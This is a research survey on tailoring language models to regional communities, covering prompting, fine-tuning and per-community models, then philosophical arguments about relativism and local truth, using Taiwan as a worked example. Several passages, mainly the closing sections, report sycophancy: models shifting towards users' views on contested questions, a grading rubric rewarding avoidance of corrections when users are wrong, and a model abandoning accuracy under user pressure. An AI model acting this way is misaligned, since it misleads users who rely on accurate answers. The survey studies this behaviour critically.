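Estimating *L* for every question and place is also a huge task, and Janowicz and colleagues propose using geography to fill the gaps. Nearby regions tend to have similar regulations and customs, so a model could use the norms of neighbouring places to infer those of a place with little data. This seems sensible for dining manners, but in the case of the spring it could lead a model to repeat the false cure in the next valley too, where perhaps nobody believed it.

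### Instructions and context

A developer can try to make a model fit a community by changing the model's input, changing the model itself, or combining several models. Changing the input is the easiest, since an instruction such as "the user is from Brazil" requires no training. Such instructions improved the match with survey answers in some of the tests described earlier, but other results are weaker. In *PLURAL*, they reduced the error of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by only 1.4% to 6.3% for five countries, too little to rule out chance. *PLURAL* also reports mixed results from giving the model the target country's actual scores on the test's scales.

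A changed answer is not necessarily a more faithful one, because a model told that its user is Brazilian may simply fall back on stereotypes. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want researchers to measure the distance to real people's answers before and after the instruction:

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_g) - D(P_{s=g}, P_g)$$

*P_g* is the real spread of answers in group *g*, *P₀* is the model's usual spread, and *P_{s=g}* is its spread after the instruction. A positive result means the model moved closer to the group. They also recommend including questions on which groups agree, because any differences the model produces there are invented.

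More detailed context seems to help. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on material from 6,919 communities on the discussion site Reddit. In one task, a model read a profile of a community and a post, then picked the reply that it predicted the community's votes had favoured. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, succeeded 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing among an average of four replies. Models did better when they could read the community's conversations instead of a summary, and worse on communities with few subscribers. Reddit forums differ from countries, and newer models may do better. But if the same pattern holds for places, instructions will work worst for the small communities that general models already have the least information about.

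*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models present a smaller range of views once a user has revealed a belief, and attributes this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy. If a model guesses a user's beliefs from their location, an instruction that gives the location to make the model more steerable could also make it less Overton-pluralistic.

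### Training on a community's answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a smaller set of examples. The most direct version trains a model to reproduce the percentages in an opinion poll. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with a small Llama model and 1,506 questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans. Training minimised

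$$-\sum_{x}\sum_{v} P(v \mid x)\, \ln Q(v \mid x)$$

where *P* is the share of people who chose option *v* and *Q* is the probability that the model gives it. This total is lowest when the two match. The scores in ordinary feedback training, by contrast, have no such target, and a model can earn the most by always giving the top-scoring answer.

The method brought the model's answers closer to American opinion. On questions the model had not seen in training, their average distance from that opinion was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the whole set. Training on one topic, such as politics, nearly always improved the match on others, such as trust in institutions. But the trained model did worse on a general-knowledge exam in almost every subject shown. When Jo instead trained it on answers from the quiz show *Family Feud*, its exam results improved, but it began telling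 jokes without punchlines and cut off about a third of its stories. The model has only a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and larger models may have fewer of these problems.

Most poll answers are a few words long, while people ask chatbots for advice in full sentences. *PLURAL* tried to bridge this difference using survey answers from 100 respondents in each of 20 countries. Language models turned each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fitted the person's values and one that didn't, which produced about 500,000 examples. For each of five countries, *PLURAL* then trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other one without a separate reward model.

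The researchers tested the trained models on 900 dilemmas from a different framework, which scores national cultures on nine dimensions such as assertiveness and respect for hierarchy. *PLURAL* reports that the average error fell by 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India, with the other countries in between, and that general knowledge did not suffer. People in India, Brazil and Japan also compared replies from the trained and original models without knowing which was which, and judged the trained model's reply more typical of their country's values 66% of the time. The result for Brazil alone, 58%, could be chance. The researchers had picked dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the advantage would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

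Although each model moved towards its own country, the five remained much alike. They kept only about 18% of the variation between the real countries. Training the models to imitate the preferred replies, instead of comparing pairs, raised this to 30%. A developer could therefore release an Indian and a Japanese version that both beat the original model on a test of local fit but still sound very similar.

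### When local values conflict with safety

A community's ratings also reflect how much harm it tolerates. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies to prompts about gender. Men rated the same replies as 18% less toxic than women did. The researchers then trained seven models on ratings from one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity, on average, than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. These differences are modest, and another language model scored the replies, although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

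How developers handle disagreement among raters made a larger difference. On the study's scale, toxicity fell by 0.242 when Ali and colleagues trained on every individual rating, by 0.158 when they used the majority's rating, and by only 0.039 when they kept just the replies on which all raters agreed. They conclude that including more perspectives improves safety instead of reducing it. That may be too strong, because toxicity fell nearly as much, by 0.229, when they used the average rating, which doesn't preserve who disagreed. The smaller reductions seem to come from discarding minority ratings.

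Training for a second quality also reduced the improvement in the first. When the researchers trained models for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, toxicity fell by 0.159, compared with 0.243 when they trained for low toxicity alone.

The conflict is sharper for some national values. The *PLURAL* dataset includes replies that defend bribery, or that say men have a greater right to jobs than women, wherever the survey respondents held those views. Yet the trained models barely moved towards their countries' scores on gender equality. *PLURAL* suggests this may be because earlier safety training had already taught the models to favour equal treatment. If so, a developer who wanted a closer fit would have to weaken that training, and *PLURAL* leaves open whether the result would be faithful representation or harmful bias.

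### Showing several views at once

Training for Overton pluralism instead aims to get more views into one reply. Current models leave out many views. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,208 Americans how well eight models' replies to 60 questions represented their own views. They grouped the participants by opinion and counted a group as covered if its ratings passed a threshold. On average, the models covered between 35% and 41% of the groups.

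A cautious, centrist tone doesn't make a model fit different communities. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) notes a moderate negative correlation between how many viewpoints models covered and how politically neutral they were. One possible reason is that a bland reply leaves out the arguments each side cares about.

Ordinary alignment training may already push models some way towards Overton pluralism. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) re-examined evidence that trained models give less varied answers than base models, which researchers had taken as a loss of diversity. It found that training removes irrelevant and unhelpful answers, and that trained models' longer replies combine points the base model would have spread over several replies. Two trained replies can therefore look more alike even though each contains more viewpoints.

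Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded a model directly for covering more views. For each dilemma they had a list of at least five reference views. The main reward was the share of these that the model's reply expressed:

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{reference views that the reply matches}}{\text{all reference views}}$$

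A program paired each view in the reply with at most one view on the list, so a vague sentence could not count several times. A second reward discouraged restating a view in different words. If a reply listed five views and two of them were the same, it got four-fifths of that reward. The model wrote several replies to each dilemma, and training made those that scored above their average more likely.

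A model with 3 billion parameters scored 27.2 out of 100 for expressing the reference views when the researchers simply asked it for several perspectives, and 46.7 after training. It beat GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, by 37.4% on the main test. However, language models generated the reference views, which people then reviewed, and the training rewards a model for matching those views whether or not they are true. This suits moral dilemmas, but if a developer drew up a list of popular beliefs about a vaccine in the same way, the training would produce false balance.

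### Combining community models

Instead of training one model to represent everybody, developers can train a separate model for each community and let a main model draw on them. In 2024 Feng and colleagues built a system of this kind called Modular Pluralism. To show a range of views, the community models each comment on the question and another model merges their comments into one reply. To match a population's spread of opinion, the system averages the community models' answers:

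$$P_M(y \mid x) = \sum_{k} \alpha_k\, P_k(y \mid x)$$

*P_k* is the distribution of answers from community *k*'s model, and *α_k* is the community's weight, such as the share of Democrats among American voters. The weights add up to 1.

This arrangement makes it easier to see whose views went into an answer, and a developer can add a community without retraining the main model. But it is slower, because several models have to run for each question, and Fu and colleagues' single trained model beat it by 19.1% in their tests. A deeper problem, Jo points out, is that the method assumes each community model represents its community well, which is hard to test.

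The choice of communities matters as much as the quality of their models. Suppose a developer gives four community models equal weight. If the developer then splits one religious community into two models, one for each denomination, and keeps all the weights equal, that community's weight rises from a quarter to two-fifths even though nobody's views have changed. Weighting by population avoids this only if the groups don't overlap and together include everyone. Wu and Bodhwani note that no choice of weights can include a community that has no model.

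### Why regional models can be fluent but foreign

*Fluent but Foreign* shows how hard it is for a country to get local fit by building its own model, as many hope to do. The study tested six Indian models and six global ones. Without special instructions, every Indian model was further from the average Indian on the Inglehart-Welzel map of cultural values than the average American was. Telling the models to answer as an average person in India moved the global models about 20% closer to India, but the Indian models only 6% closer.

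The researchers also used 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans disagree. They scored each model from −1 (the closest possible match to American opinion) to +1 (the closest possible match to Indian opinion). Sarvam-M, which had come closest to India on the map, scored about −0.22. It leaned further towards American opinion than the global model its developers had built it on, which came from the French company Mistral.

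On one survey question, 53% of Indians said military rule would be a somewhat or very good way to govern their country, compared with 17% of Americans. Sarvam-M put 98% of its probability on "very bad", which 63% of Americans and 17% of Indians chose. So the model was closer to American opinion, but far more one-sided than Americans are. Some of what these tests measure as an American outlook may come from models' tendency to put most of their probability on a single answer.

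Regional training did not reliably add local knowledge either. On 46 multiple-choice questions about Indian customs, Sarvam-M got 79% right and its Mistral base model got 81%. Another Indian model, Gajendra, got 45%, while its base model got 57%. The researchers compared four Indian models with their base models, and only one improved, from 50% to 53%. That model lost 8 points on questions about the United States.

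The problem also appeared when people used the models. The researchers asked 115 Indians to write short pieces about subjects such as a favourite festival or food, some with suggestions from Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. Both models introduced Westernized or exotic phrasing, the way a foreigner might describe India.

*Fluent but Foreign* attributes these results to a shortage of text rooted in Indian life, especially for pre-training. The success of *PLURAL* supports part of this explanation. Its researchers also started from an American model, but they trained it on what people in a country value, while most regional developers train on text in the country's languages. A translated American article teaches a model Hindi but nothing about India. *Fluent but Foreign* covers only one country, though, and five of its six Indian models have 12 billion parameters or fewer, so its findings may not apply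 to larger models that a country trains from scratch.

The survey questions are also a flawed measure of local fit, because the answers can depend on facts as well as values. One asks how great a danger Iran's government poses to stability in the Middle East and to world peace. About 13% of Indians and 51% of Americans answered "a great danger", and Sarvam-M gave that answer 48% of the time. The test counts this as a failure to reflect India, but a model could disagree with most Indians because it had better or worse information about what Iran's government does and is likely to do.

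## Can facts be local, or only values and descriptions?

When a model and most Indians disagree about how much danger Iran's government poses, somebody may be mistaken, or they may mean different things by "danger". Relativists about truth think both could also be right by their own standards. They hold that what is true for one social group may not be true for another, and that there is no neutral standpoint for deciding between them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Relativism*). If that were so for ordinary events, an adviser could tell each country a different history and be accurate each time.

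Most of what people call local reality doesn't require facts themselves to be local. People in different countries can have different laws, use different loaded words and even hold different reasonable beliefs while living in the same world.

### Facts that depend on place, time or acceptance

When a fact depends on place or time, the same sentence can be true in one setting and false in another. *Making sense of relative truth* (MacFarlane, 2005) gives the example of a note on an office door reading "I'll be back in a minute", which is true on some days and false on others. A less obvious example is the end of the Second World War in Europe, which Britain and France mark on 8 May and Russia marks on 9 May. Germany's surrender took effect late in the evening of 8 May by Central European time, when it was already past midnight in Moscow. Both dates are therefore correct once the time zone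 is specified, although the difference can look like a clash of national memories.

Other facts exist only because people accept them. The philosopher John Searle called these institutional facts. *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics* explains that, on his account, people create them by jointly assigning a status to something that already exists. The general form is "X counts as Y in context C". A printed piece of paper (X) counts as money (Y) in Japan (C), and it would stop being money if people stopped treating it as money.

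Searle also held that every institutional fact rests on some "brute" fact, one that does not depend on human institutions, even if that fact is only a blip on a computer disk. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, an exchange with Searle, Barry Smith objects that such a blip merely represents money, since nobody can spend it. The objection is about what money is made of, and both agree that money would not exist without people.

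Times Higher Education's *To know for a fact* describes a hard case from Korea in the 1950s. American officials called the fighting a "conflict" and a "police action" because "war" carried rights and duties under American and international law. The choice of name did not change the killing, so "The United States was at war in Korea" can be false as a statement about legal status but true as a description of what soldiers were doing.

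Acceptance creates these facts, but they are true for everyone, not only for the people who accept them. Someone in Peru who says that yen are not money in Japan is wrong, even though no Peruvian helped to make them money. Acceptance also doesn't decide every case. A forged banknote that circulates unnoticed for years is still a forgery, because only the central bank's notes count under the rule people accept.

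Another objection to the account, from Miller's *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, is that it makes human rights depend on people accepting them. If so, enslaved people in a society that recognised no right to freedom would have had no such right. The objection no longer applies if legal and moral status are separate. It is an institutional fact that slavery was legal in Alabama in 1850, but the law could not make slavery right.

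### Words that describe and judge at once

Some words both describe an event and judge it. On 5 March 1770, British soldiers fired into a crowd in Boston and killed five people. That year a pamphlet printed in Boston called the event a "Horrid Massacre", and one printed in London called it an "Unhappy Disturbance". Both sides agreed that five people had died. They disagreed about how far the crowd had threatened the soldiers, which is a question of fact, and about whether the threat excused the shooting, which is a moral and legal question.

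Similarly, people who call someone a "terrorist" usually mean that the person attacks civilians for a political purpose, and they also condemn the person. People who say "freedom fighter" are describing the purpose and approving of it. One person can fit both descriptions, so two newspapers that choose different words may still agree about every event. But separating the description from the verdict doesn't remove every dispute, because people also disagree about what counts as terrorism, such as whether an attack on off-duty soldiers does.

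The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that certain concepts, plausibly including "blasphemous", are available only to people who share a way of life. An atheist can learn to predict which cartoons believers will call blasphemous, but may never use the word in earnest, because doing so treats something as sacred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as a weak form of relativism, because it holds only that the believer's claim can't be expressed in the atheist's vocabulary. Strong relativism holds that the same claim is true in one community and false in another. Williams's view is a good reason to learn a community's words before describing its life, but it doesn't imply that facts such as the community's death toll could differ from what a careful count would find.

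### When the evidence leaves room for disagreement

A question is unsettled if it has an answer but the available evidence does not establish what it is. People can then reasonably disagree, and their beliefs may vary by country or religion.

Philosophers often discuss whether facts can be local using the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine, who warned him not to promote the theory that the earth goes round the sun. Richard Rorty denied that any objective standard made Galileo's appeal to the telescope better than Bellarmine's appeal to scripture. In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), a well-known attack on relativism, Paul Boghossian replied that Bellarmine had no rival system of reasoning, because he too relied on his eyes to read the Bible and expected its words to be the same tomorrow as they were today.

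In *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes*, MacFarlane argues that this reply fails because someone who trusts both eyesight and revelation must still decide how much weight to give each when they conflict. He also notes that Boghossian repeats an apocryphal story in which Bellarmine refuses to look through the telescope. The problem is more interesting if Bellarmine did look, because then he and Galileo drew different conclusions from the same evidence.

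Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs, shows how this can happen without either man reasoning badly. For a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

The last fraction is the odds a person gave *H* beforehand, and the fraction before it measures how strongly the evidence favours *H*. Suppose Galileo starts with even odds that the earth moves, while Bellarmine, who trusts his reading of scripture, starts at 1,000 to 1 against. Both then make an observation that is 100 times more likely if the earth moves than if it doesn't. Galileo now gives odds of 100 to 1 in favour, while Bellarmine still gives 10 to 1 against. A second, independent observation of the same strength would bring Bellarmine to 10 to 1 in favour.

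MacFarlane accepts that Bellarmine is "no less justified, given his starting points" than Galileo. Relativists are right to this extent, since what a person ought to believe can depend on what they believed before. But the earth was moving regardless of what either man was justified in believing. The two men would approach agreement if evidence kept arriving, they agreed about its strength, and neither began with complete certainty. If no more evidence is available, as with a killing that nobody could investigate, people may disagree forever about a question that has one true answer.

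### Goodman's many worlds

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made one of the most serious attempts to show that the world itself varies with the description. *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978) begins its argument with two statements, "The sun always moves" and "The sun never moves". Most people would add a frame of reference to each, so that both can be true of one world. Goodman replied that we can then say how things are under one frame or another, but not how the world is apart from every frame.

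In *Notes on the Well-Made World* (1984), Goodman concluded, "Some truths conflict." He argued that adding "relative to the sun" to "the earth moves" doesn't resolve the conflict. The result might mean "if the sun is at rest, then the earth moves", but "the sun is at rest" needs its own frame of reference, and so on without end.

Physicists can convert a description of motion from one frame of reference to another, but nobody has a rule for converting physics into Van Gogh's way of seeing, or Van Gogh's into Canaletto's. Goodman therefore suggested that for many purposes we can treat correct versions of the world as our worlds, and do without a single world behind them. He called the result "a radical relativism under rigorous restraints". He held that some versions are wrong and accepted the sciences "at full value", so his view doesn't support a valley community's belief that its spring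 water cures diabetes.

The main objection is that making a description is different from making the thing it describes. Goodman's favourite example was the Big Dipper, which exists as a figure only because people grouped those stars together. Hilary Putnam accepted this for the constellation but not for the stars in it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*. People decided what the word "star" covers, but that decision didn't make anything in the sky fit the word. Putnam also doubted that the versions really conflict, since two statements contradict each other only if their words mean the same thing in both.

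Putnam had his own argument for plurality. If three things lie on a table, an ordinary person counts three objects. A logician who also counts every combination of them as an object gets seven. Putnam took this to show that the number of objects depends on the scheme one chooses. Searle, reviewing Boghossian's book in The New York Review of Books, compared Putnam's example to a dinner party where one host counts eight people and another counts four couples. Once the hosts say what they are counting, each count has only one correct answer.

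Boghossian thinks such arguments rest on confusing two claims. People do choose their vocabulary to suit their needs and interests, but it doesn't follow that the facts they state in that vocabulary depend on the choice. Similarly, describing an event in a local frame doesn't make the facts about it local. Indian and British historians can have good reasons for naming the uprising of 1857 differently, but the name they choose doesn't change who besieged Delhi.

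### Does relativism refute itself?

Boghossian's central example is a dispute about where Native Americans came from. Archaeologists say the ancestors of Native Americans crossed the Bering Strait from Asia, while some Native American traditions say they came up from inside the earth. One anthropologist called the Zuni view "just as valid" as the archaeological one. A relativist removes the contradiction between the two accounts by adding "according to our theory" to one and "according to theirs" to the other.

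The oldest objection, which goes back to Plato, applies relativism to itself. If "all truth is relative" is true for everybody, at least one truth is not relative, and if it is true only for relativists, other people can ignore it. Boghossian doesn't find this decisive, because relativism might be true relative to a theory that everyone, relativist or not, would do well to accept. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that the same question comes up again, because we still have to say whether this possibility holds absolutely or only relatively.

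A better reply is to state the doctrine more carefully. Steven Hales conceded that "everything is relative" is inconsistent, but argued that "everything that is true is relatively true" is consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a difficulty remains because arguing for a view normally means trying to show opponents that they are wrong. A relativist can therefore hold the doctrine consistently but has trouble explaining why anyone else should adopt it.

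Boghossian preferred a different argument, about the relativist's rewritten claims, such as "According to a theory that we accept, there have been dinosaurs." If that is an absolute fact, then the relativist accepts absolute facts about what people believe but denies them about dinosaurs, which seems backwards. If it is only a relative fact, it needs a second "according to" in front of the first, then a third, and so on without end, and nobody can mean an infinitely long sentence.

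Searle thought these problems came from a simpler one. The relativist avoids the contradiction by changing the subject. The archaeologists' claim is about people walking from one continent to another, while the rewritten version is about what archaeologists think.

Wright's *Fear of relativism?* (2008) gives the best answer to this line of attack. It distinguishes judging something by certain standards from judging that those standards require a particular verdict. A figure-skating judge who calls a routine graceful relies on standards, but she is talking about the routine. Likewise, a relativist can say that the truth of "there have been dinosaurs" is relative without adding "according to our theory" to the sentence. This avoids the endless rewriting and keeps the claim about dinosaurs. But the relativist must still answer Harvey Siegel's question of what "true for my community" means beyond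 "believed in my community".

### Truth relative to an assessor

MacFarlane has the most precise answer. He considers "Helen was beautiful at the beginning of the Trojan War" and separates the context of use, in which someone says the sentence, from the context of assessment, in which someone judges it. Writing these as *C_U* and *C_A*, and the claim that the sentence *S* expresses as *p*, a relativist about beauty holds that

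$$S \text{ is true at } (C_U, C_A) \iff p \text{ is true given the world at } C_U \text{ and the standards at } C_A$$

Contextualism, a less radical view, uses the standards at *C_U* instead. On this view, whether a Greek poet spoke truly about Helen depends on the poet's taste, so the answer is the same for everyone who asks. Under relativism, it depends on the taste of whoever is asking, so two readers can disagree about one claim and each be right by their own standards.

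To show that this is more than belief, MacFarlane looks at what people commit to when they assert something. At a minimum, they must withdraw it if someone shows it was untrue. If the claim is relative, whether it was untrue depends on the standards the speaker holds when challenged. Suppose a child says fish fingers are delicious and at forty finds them revolting. If taste is relative in MacFarlane's sense, the adult has to take the claim back, and cannot defend it by saying it was true by a child's standards.

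This version also avoids the charge of self-refutation, because it concerns particular kinds of talk, which a theorist can describe in a language that contains no relative claims. In his *Précis of Assessment Sensitivity*, MacFarlane applies the idea to talk about taste, knowledge, and the future, to conditionals, and to words such as "might" and "ought", but not to claims about the deaths in a flood or the effects of a drug.

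Knowledge is the case closest to ordinary facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* explains that, on MacFarlane's view, "Galileo knows the earth revolves around the sun" can be true by one assessor's standards of knowledge and false by another's. Two communities could then both be right when they disagree about whether scientists know something, but not when they disagree about whether the earth revolves around the sun.

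MacFarlane tests whether a claim is relative by looking at how people defend and withdraw it. Suppose a historian says a flood killed 3,000 people, then moves to a country where nearly everyone says 300. If the claim were true only relative to the standards of one's community, she would have to withdraw it on arrival, even though she had learned nothing new about the flood. She might keep quiet to stay out of trouble, but nobody would think the move had proved her wrong.

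Moral claims are better candidates for local truth. Stojanovic, in *(Metaethical) Relativism*, distinguishes the view that no single morality is universally valid from the view that the truth of a moral claim depends on some further parameter. Carol Rovane gives the example of a duty to defer to one's parents, which may hold within a traditional Indian ethic but not within an individualist American one. Nobody can live by both ethics, yet on Rovane's view neither side is mistaken.

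Critics reply that moral relativism makes moral disagreement hard to understand. Jussi Suikkanen points to the old puzzle of whether to push a man off a bridge to save five others. Utilitarians and Kantians agree about what each theory implies, but they still disagree about whether to push him. Relativists also struggle to explain why abolishing slavery was progress rather than just a change in moral code. Philosophers remain divided, so the view that moral truth is local is still a serious option, unlike the view that a death toll can be true in one place and false in another.

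### Objectivity through criticism

One can reject local truth and still think that a single group of experts, reasoning alone, will get things wrong. Helen Longino developed this middle view in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). Evidence supports a theory only when combined with background assumptions, and people who share an assumption rarely notice it. Longino's best-known example concerns chipped stones from early human sites. Researchers who assumed that men's hunting drove human evolution interpreted them as hunting tools, while those who gave women's gathering a larger role interpreted them as tools for collecting and preparing plants, and the stones alone were not enough to settle which interpretation was right.

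Longino concluded that objectivity belongs to communities more than to individuals, and comes in degrees. A community is more objective if it provides places to publish criticism, changes its views in response, holds people to shared public standards, and gives everyone a fair hearing whatever their social position, though differences in expertise may still count.

This is a strong reason to include fishers, villagers and foreign scholars in an inquiry, because they are likely to notice assumptions that the usual experts share. The result is a better shared account, as in the case of the fishers' spawning ground. Critics also have a duty to respond. A group that keeps repeating a claim about a vaccine without answering the trials against it is not owed another hearing.

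Relativism would protect such groups from criticism, but Boghossian points out that it would protect the powerful too. If each group has its own standards, the oppressed cannot criticise the powerful either. For example, villagers who say that the army killed their neighbours need this to be true in the capital as well, not only in their village.

### Is Taiwan a country?

"Taiwan is a country," which Beijing denies and many people in Taipei affirm, combines several claims, and both governments could check most of them.

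| Claim | Kind of claim | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The government in Taipei runs Taiwan, and the one in Beijing does not | Fact about who governs | Settled: true |
| Other states recognise the government in Taipei | Institutional fact that changes over time | Settled: twelve did after Nauru switched to Beijing in January 2024 |
| Taiwan has a seat at the United Nations | Institutional fact | Settled: false |
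| Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China | Legal status, which depends on whose law | True under Beijing's constitution, false under Taipei's |
| Taiwan counts as a foreign country in American statutes | Legal status, which depends on whose law | True under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 |
| Taiwan is a state in international law | Legal interpretation | Disputed |
| Taiwan ought to be independent, or ought to join the mainland | Value judgement | No factual answer |

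The first row is about things anyone can observe. Taiwan's voters choose their president, and officials in Taipei collect the taxes, command the army and issue the passports. The People's Republic has never governed the island. A Chinese official may call that government illegitimate, but this is a judgement about its right to rule.

The legal rows fit Searle's formula. A territory with its own people and government (X) counts as a country (Y) under one body of law (C) but not under another. The United States does not formally recognise Taiwan as a state, but a US statute requires American courts to treat it as they would a foreign country. Both facts hold in Beijing as well as in Washington.

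Whether Taiwan is a state under international law is harder to settle. Under the Montevideo Convention of 1933, a state needs a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states, and it can exist without their recognition. Taiwan appears to meet these criteria. Under a rival theory, an entity becomes a state only when other states recognize it, and few recognize Taiwan. Some lawyers also argue that an entity has to claim statehood, and Taiwan's government has never formally declared a new state separate from China.

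The documents leave gaps too. Japan gave up Taiwan in the 1951 peace treaty, which doesn't say who should receive it. In 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to Beijing in a resolution that doesn't mention Taiwan. Beijing holds that the resolution settled the island's status, while Taipei holds that it settled only who represents China. Anyone can check the wording of both documents, but that isn't enough to determine what the law now requires.

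The word "country" is still ambiguous. People in Britain call Scotland a country without thinking it is a sovereign state. Someone who calls Taiwan a country may mean only that it has its own government and borders, and someone who refuses to may mean that it lacks a UN seat, so the two could agree on every settled row of the table.

### Two accurate answers can both mislead

Splitting a claim into parts shows which parts are factual, but not which ones to mention. Suppose one encyclopedia states that Taiwan elects its own president, has its own army and currency, and has never been under the control of the People's Republic of China. Another states that Taiwan has no UN seat, that most governments do not recognise it, and that its constitution dates from when its government ruled the Chinese mainland. All of these statements are true, but someone who read only the first encyclopedia could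 conclude that Taiwan's statehood is undisputed, and someone who read only the second could conclude that Beijing governs Taiwan.

An entry can't include every fact, so someone has to choose, and the choice reflects a view of what matters. This is the strongest remaining argument that descriptions are unavoidably local. It is a weaker claim than relativism, though, because any false conclusion readers draw from the chosen facts is false for everyone. An editor can ask readers what they concluded from an entry, compare their answers with the settled facts, and add whatever would correct their mistakes.

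The purpose of a question also narrows the choice of which facts to emphasise. A traveller who asks whether Taiwan is a country probably wants to know whether a Chinese visa will get her in. It will not, and the 1971 UN vote is of little use to her. A law student asking the same question needs to know about the vote and the treaty. When readers have no particular purpose, emphasis is a matter of judgement, and reasonable editors in different countries will choose differently.

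### How much of "local reality" is local truth

Very little of factual reality is local. Dates, laws and money vary from place to place, but a statement that specifies the place is as true for outsiders as for locals. When evidence is thin, communities can reasonably hold different beliefs, but that doesn't make each belief true. Loaded words add a community's judgments to facts that outsiders can check. The only serious case for truth that varies by community concerns values, and that case is disputed. The arguments against relativism do not prove that relative truth is impossible, but nobody has shown that claims about deaths, medicines or elections are true only relative to a community.

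For an AI system, this limits what the "locally appropriate" answers in the definition of geo-alignment can include. Chatbots in Shanghai and Taipei could use different place names and begin with the law that applies to the user, but they would have to give the same answer about who governs Taiwan. On the contested parts, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, want a model to mark the limits of any one view, point out where a user's view conflicts with the evidence or with other reasonable views, and change its position only for a reason. They argue that value conflicts are partly disputes about "which facts matter and how", so a model that agrees with each user also accepts each user's selection of facts. In their small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, both tended to move towards the user's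 view on contested questions and seldom gave a principled reason.

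## What is the case for one factual standard everywhere?

Even if no country has its own facts, a developer could still train an AI to tell each country what most people there believe. The main argument against doing so is that the AI would let down the people it was meant to serve:

1. People need accurate beliefs to get what they want, whatever that is.
2. People often approve of answers that agree with them, even when they are wrong.
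3. A model that learns to win a community's approval will therefore learn some of that community's mistakes.
4. So it will serve the community badly, judged by the community's own goals.

The argument doesn't require people to share any values. A monk and a stockbroker want very different things from life, but both need to know whether the mushrooms they have picked are poisonous.

Step 1 has exceptions. Kazeev and Phan cite psychological research suggesting that overestimating their abilities keeps people motivated, and note that overconfidence in a treatment can help patients stick to it. Someone may also need to hold a false belief to be accepted, if villagers shun anyone who doubts the healing spring. But an adviser who passes on a falsehood seldom knows what decisions people will base on it, so step 1 holds as a general rule.

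Step 3 depends on the fact that shared mistakes don't average out. Suppose 70% of raters in one country believe a false claim about a vaccine, compared with 5% of raters elsewhere, and everyone prefers the answer they believe. If *p* is the share of raters who prefer the false answer, the usual scoring method for feedback training gives that answer a lead of

$$u(\text{false}) - u(\text{true}) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

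If the country supplies 2% of a worldwide pool of raters, *p* is about 6% and the false answer trails by 2.70. If the developer uses only local raters, *p* is 70% and the false answer leads by 0.85. Switching to local raters reverses the model's answer because it removes the outsiders who would have outvoted the mistake. But a worldwide pool would also outvote the island fishers who are right about where the fish spawn. The argument therefore supports checking answers against evidence rather than replacing a local majority with a global one.

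### Do people reward agreement over truth?

Real raters don't always prefer the answer they already believe. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human ratings, using a language model to score how far each answer agreed with the user. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points among crowdworkers hired by Anthropic and 8.6 points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. The difference was only 1.5 points in the ratings that Zhang and colleagues collected in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three collections.

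Some preference for agreement is reasonable because users are often right, but it becomes a problem when they are wrong. On mistaken claims about morals and relationships, Chatbot Arena visitors favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the five-country raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. How much raters reward flattery therefore depends on who they are and what the developer asks them to judge. A developer who recruits local raters would not necessarily end up with a model that flatters users.

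A small preference can still matter, because training can exaggerate it. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a mathematical result by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia that training on ratings biased towards agreement amplifies sycophancy. Developers also use language models as raters, and the grading instructions can reward agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training under instructions that emphasised these values, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% under instructions that favoured the opposite values. The effect is modest, and the researchers deliberately picked values likely to produce it, but harmony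 is the kind of value a developer might add for a local market.

Users also seem to like an accurate assistant less. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had a simulated user repeatedly push it towards wrong answers. It ended up right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to put agreement first. The researchers then had 200 Americans each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version. Participants rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic one 4.47. They also trusted the accuracy-first version less than the one with no special instructions. But nobody had to choose between a true answer and a false one, and participants may have disliked the assistant's manner more than its accuracy.

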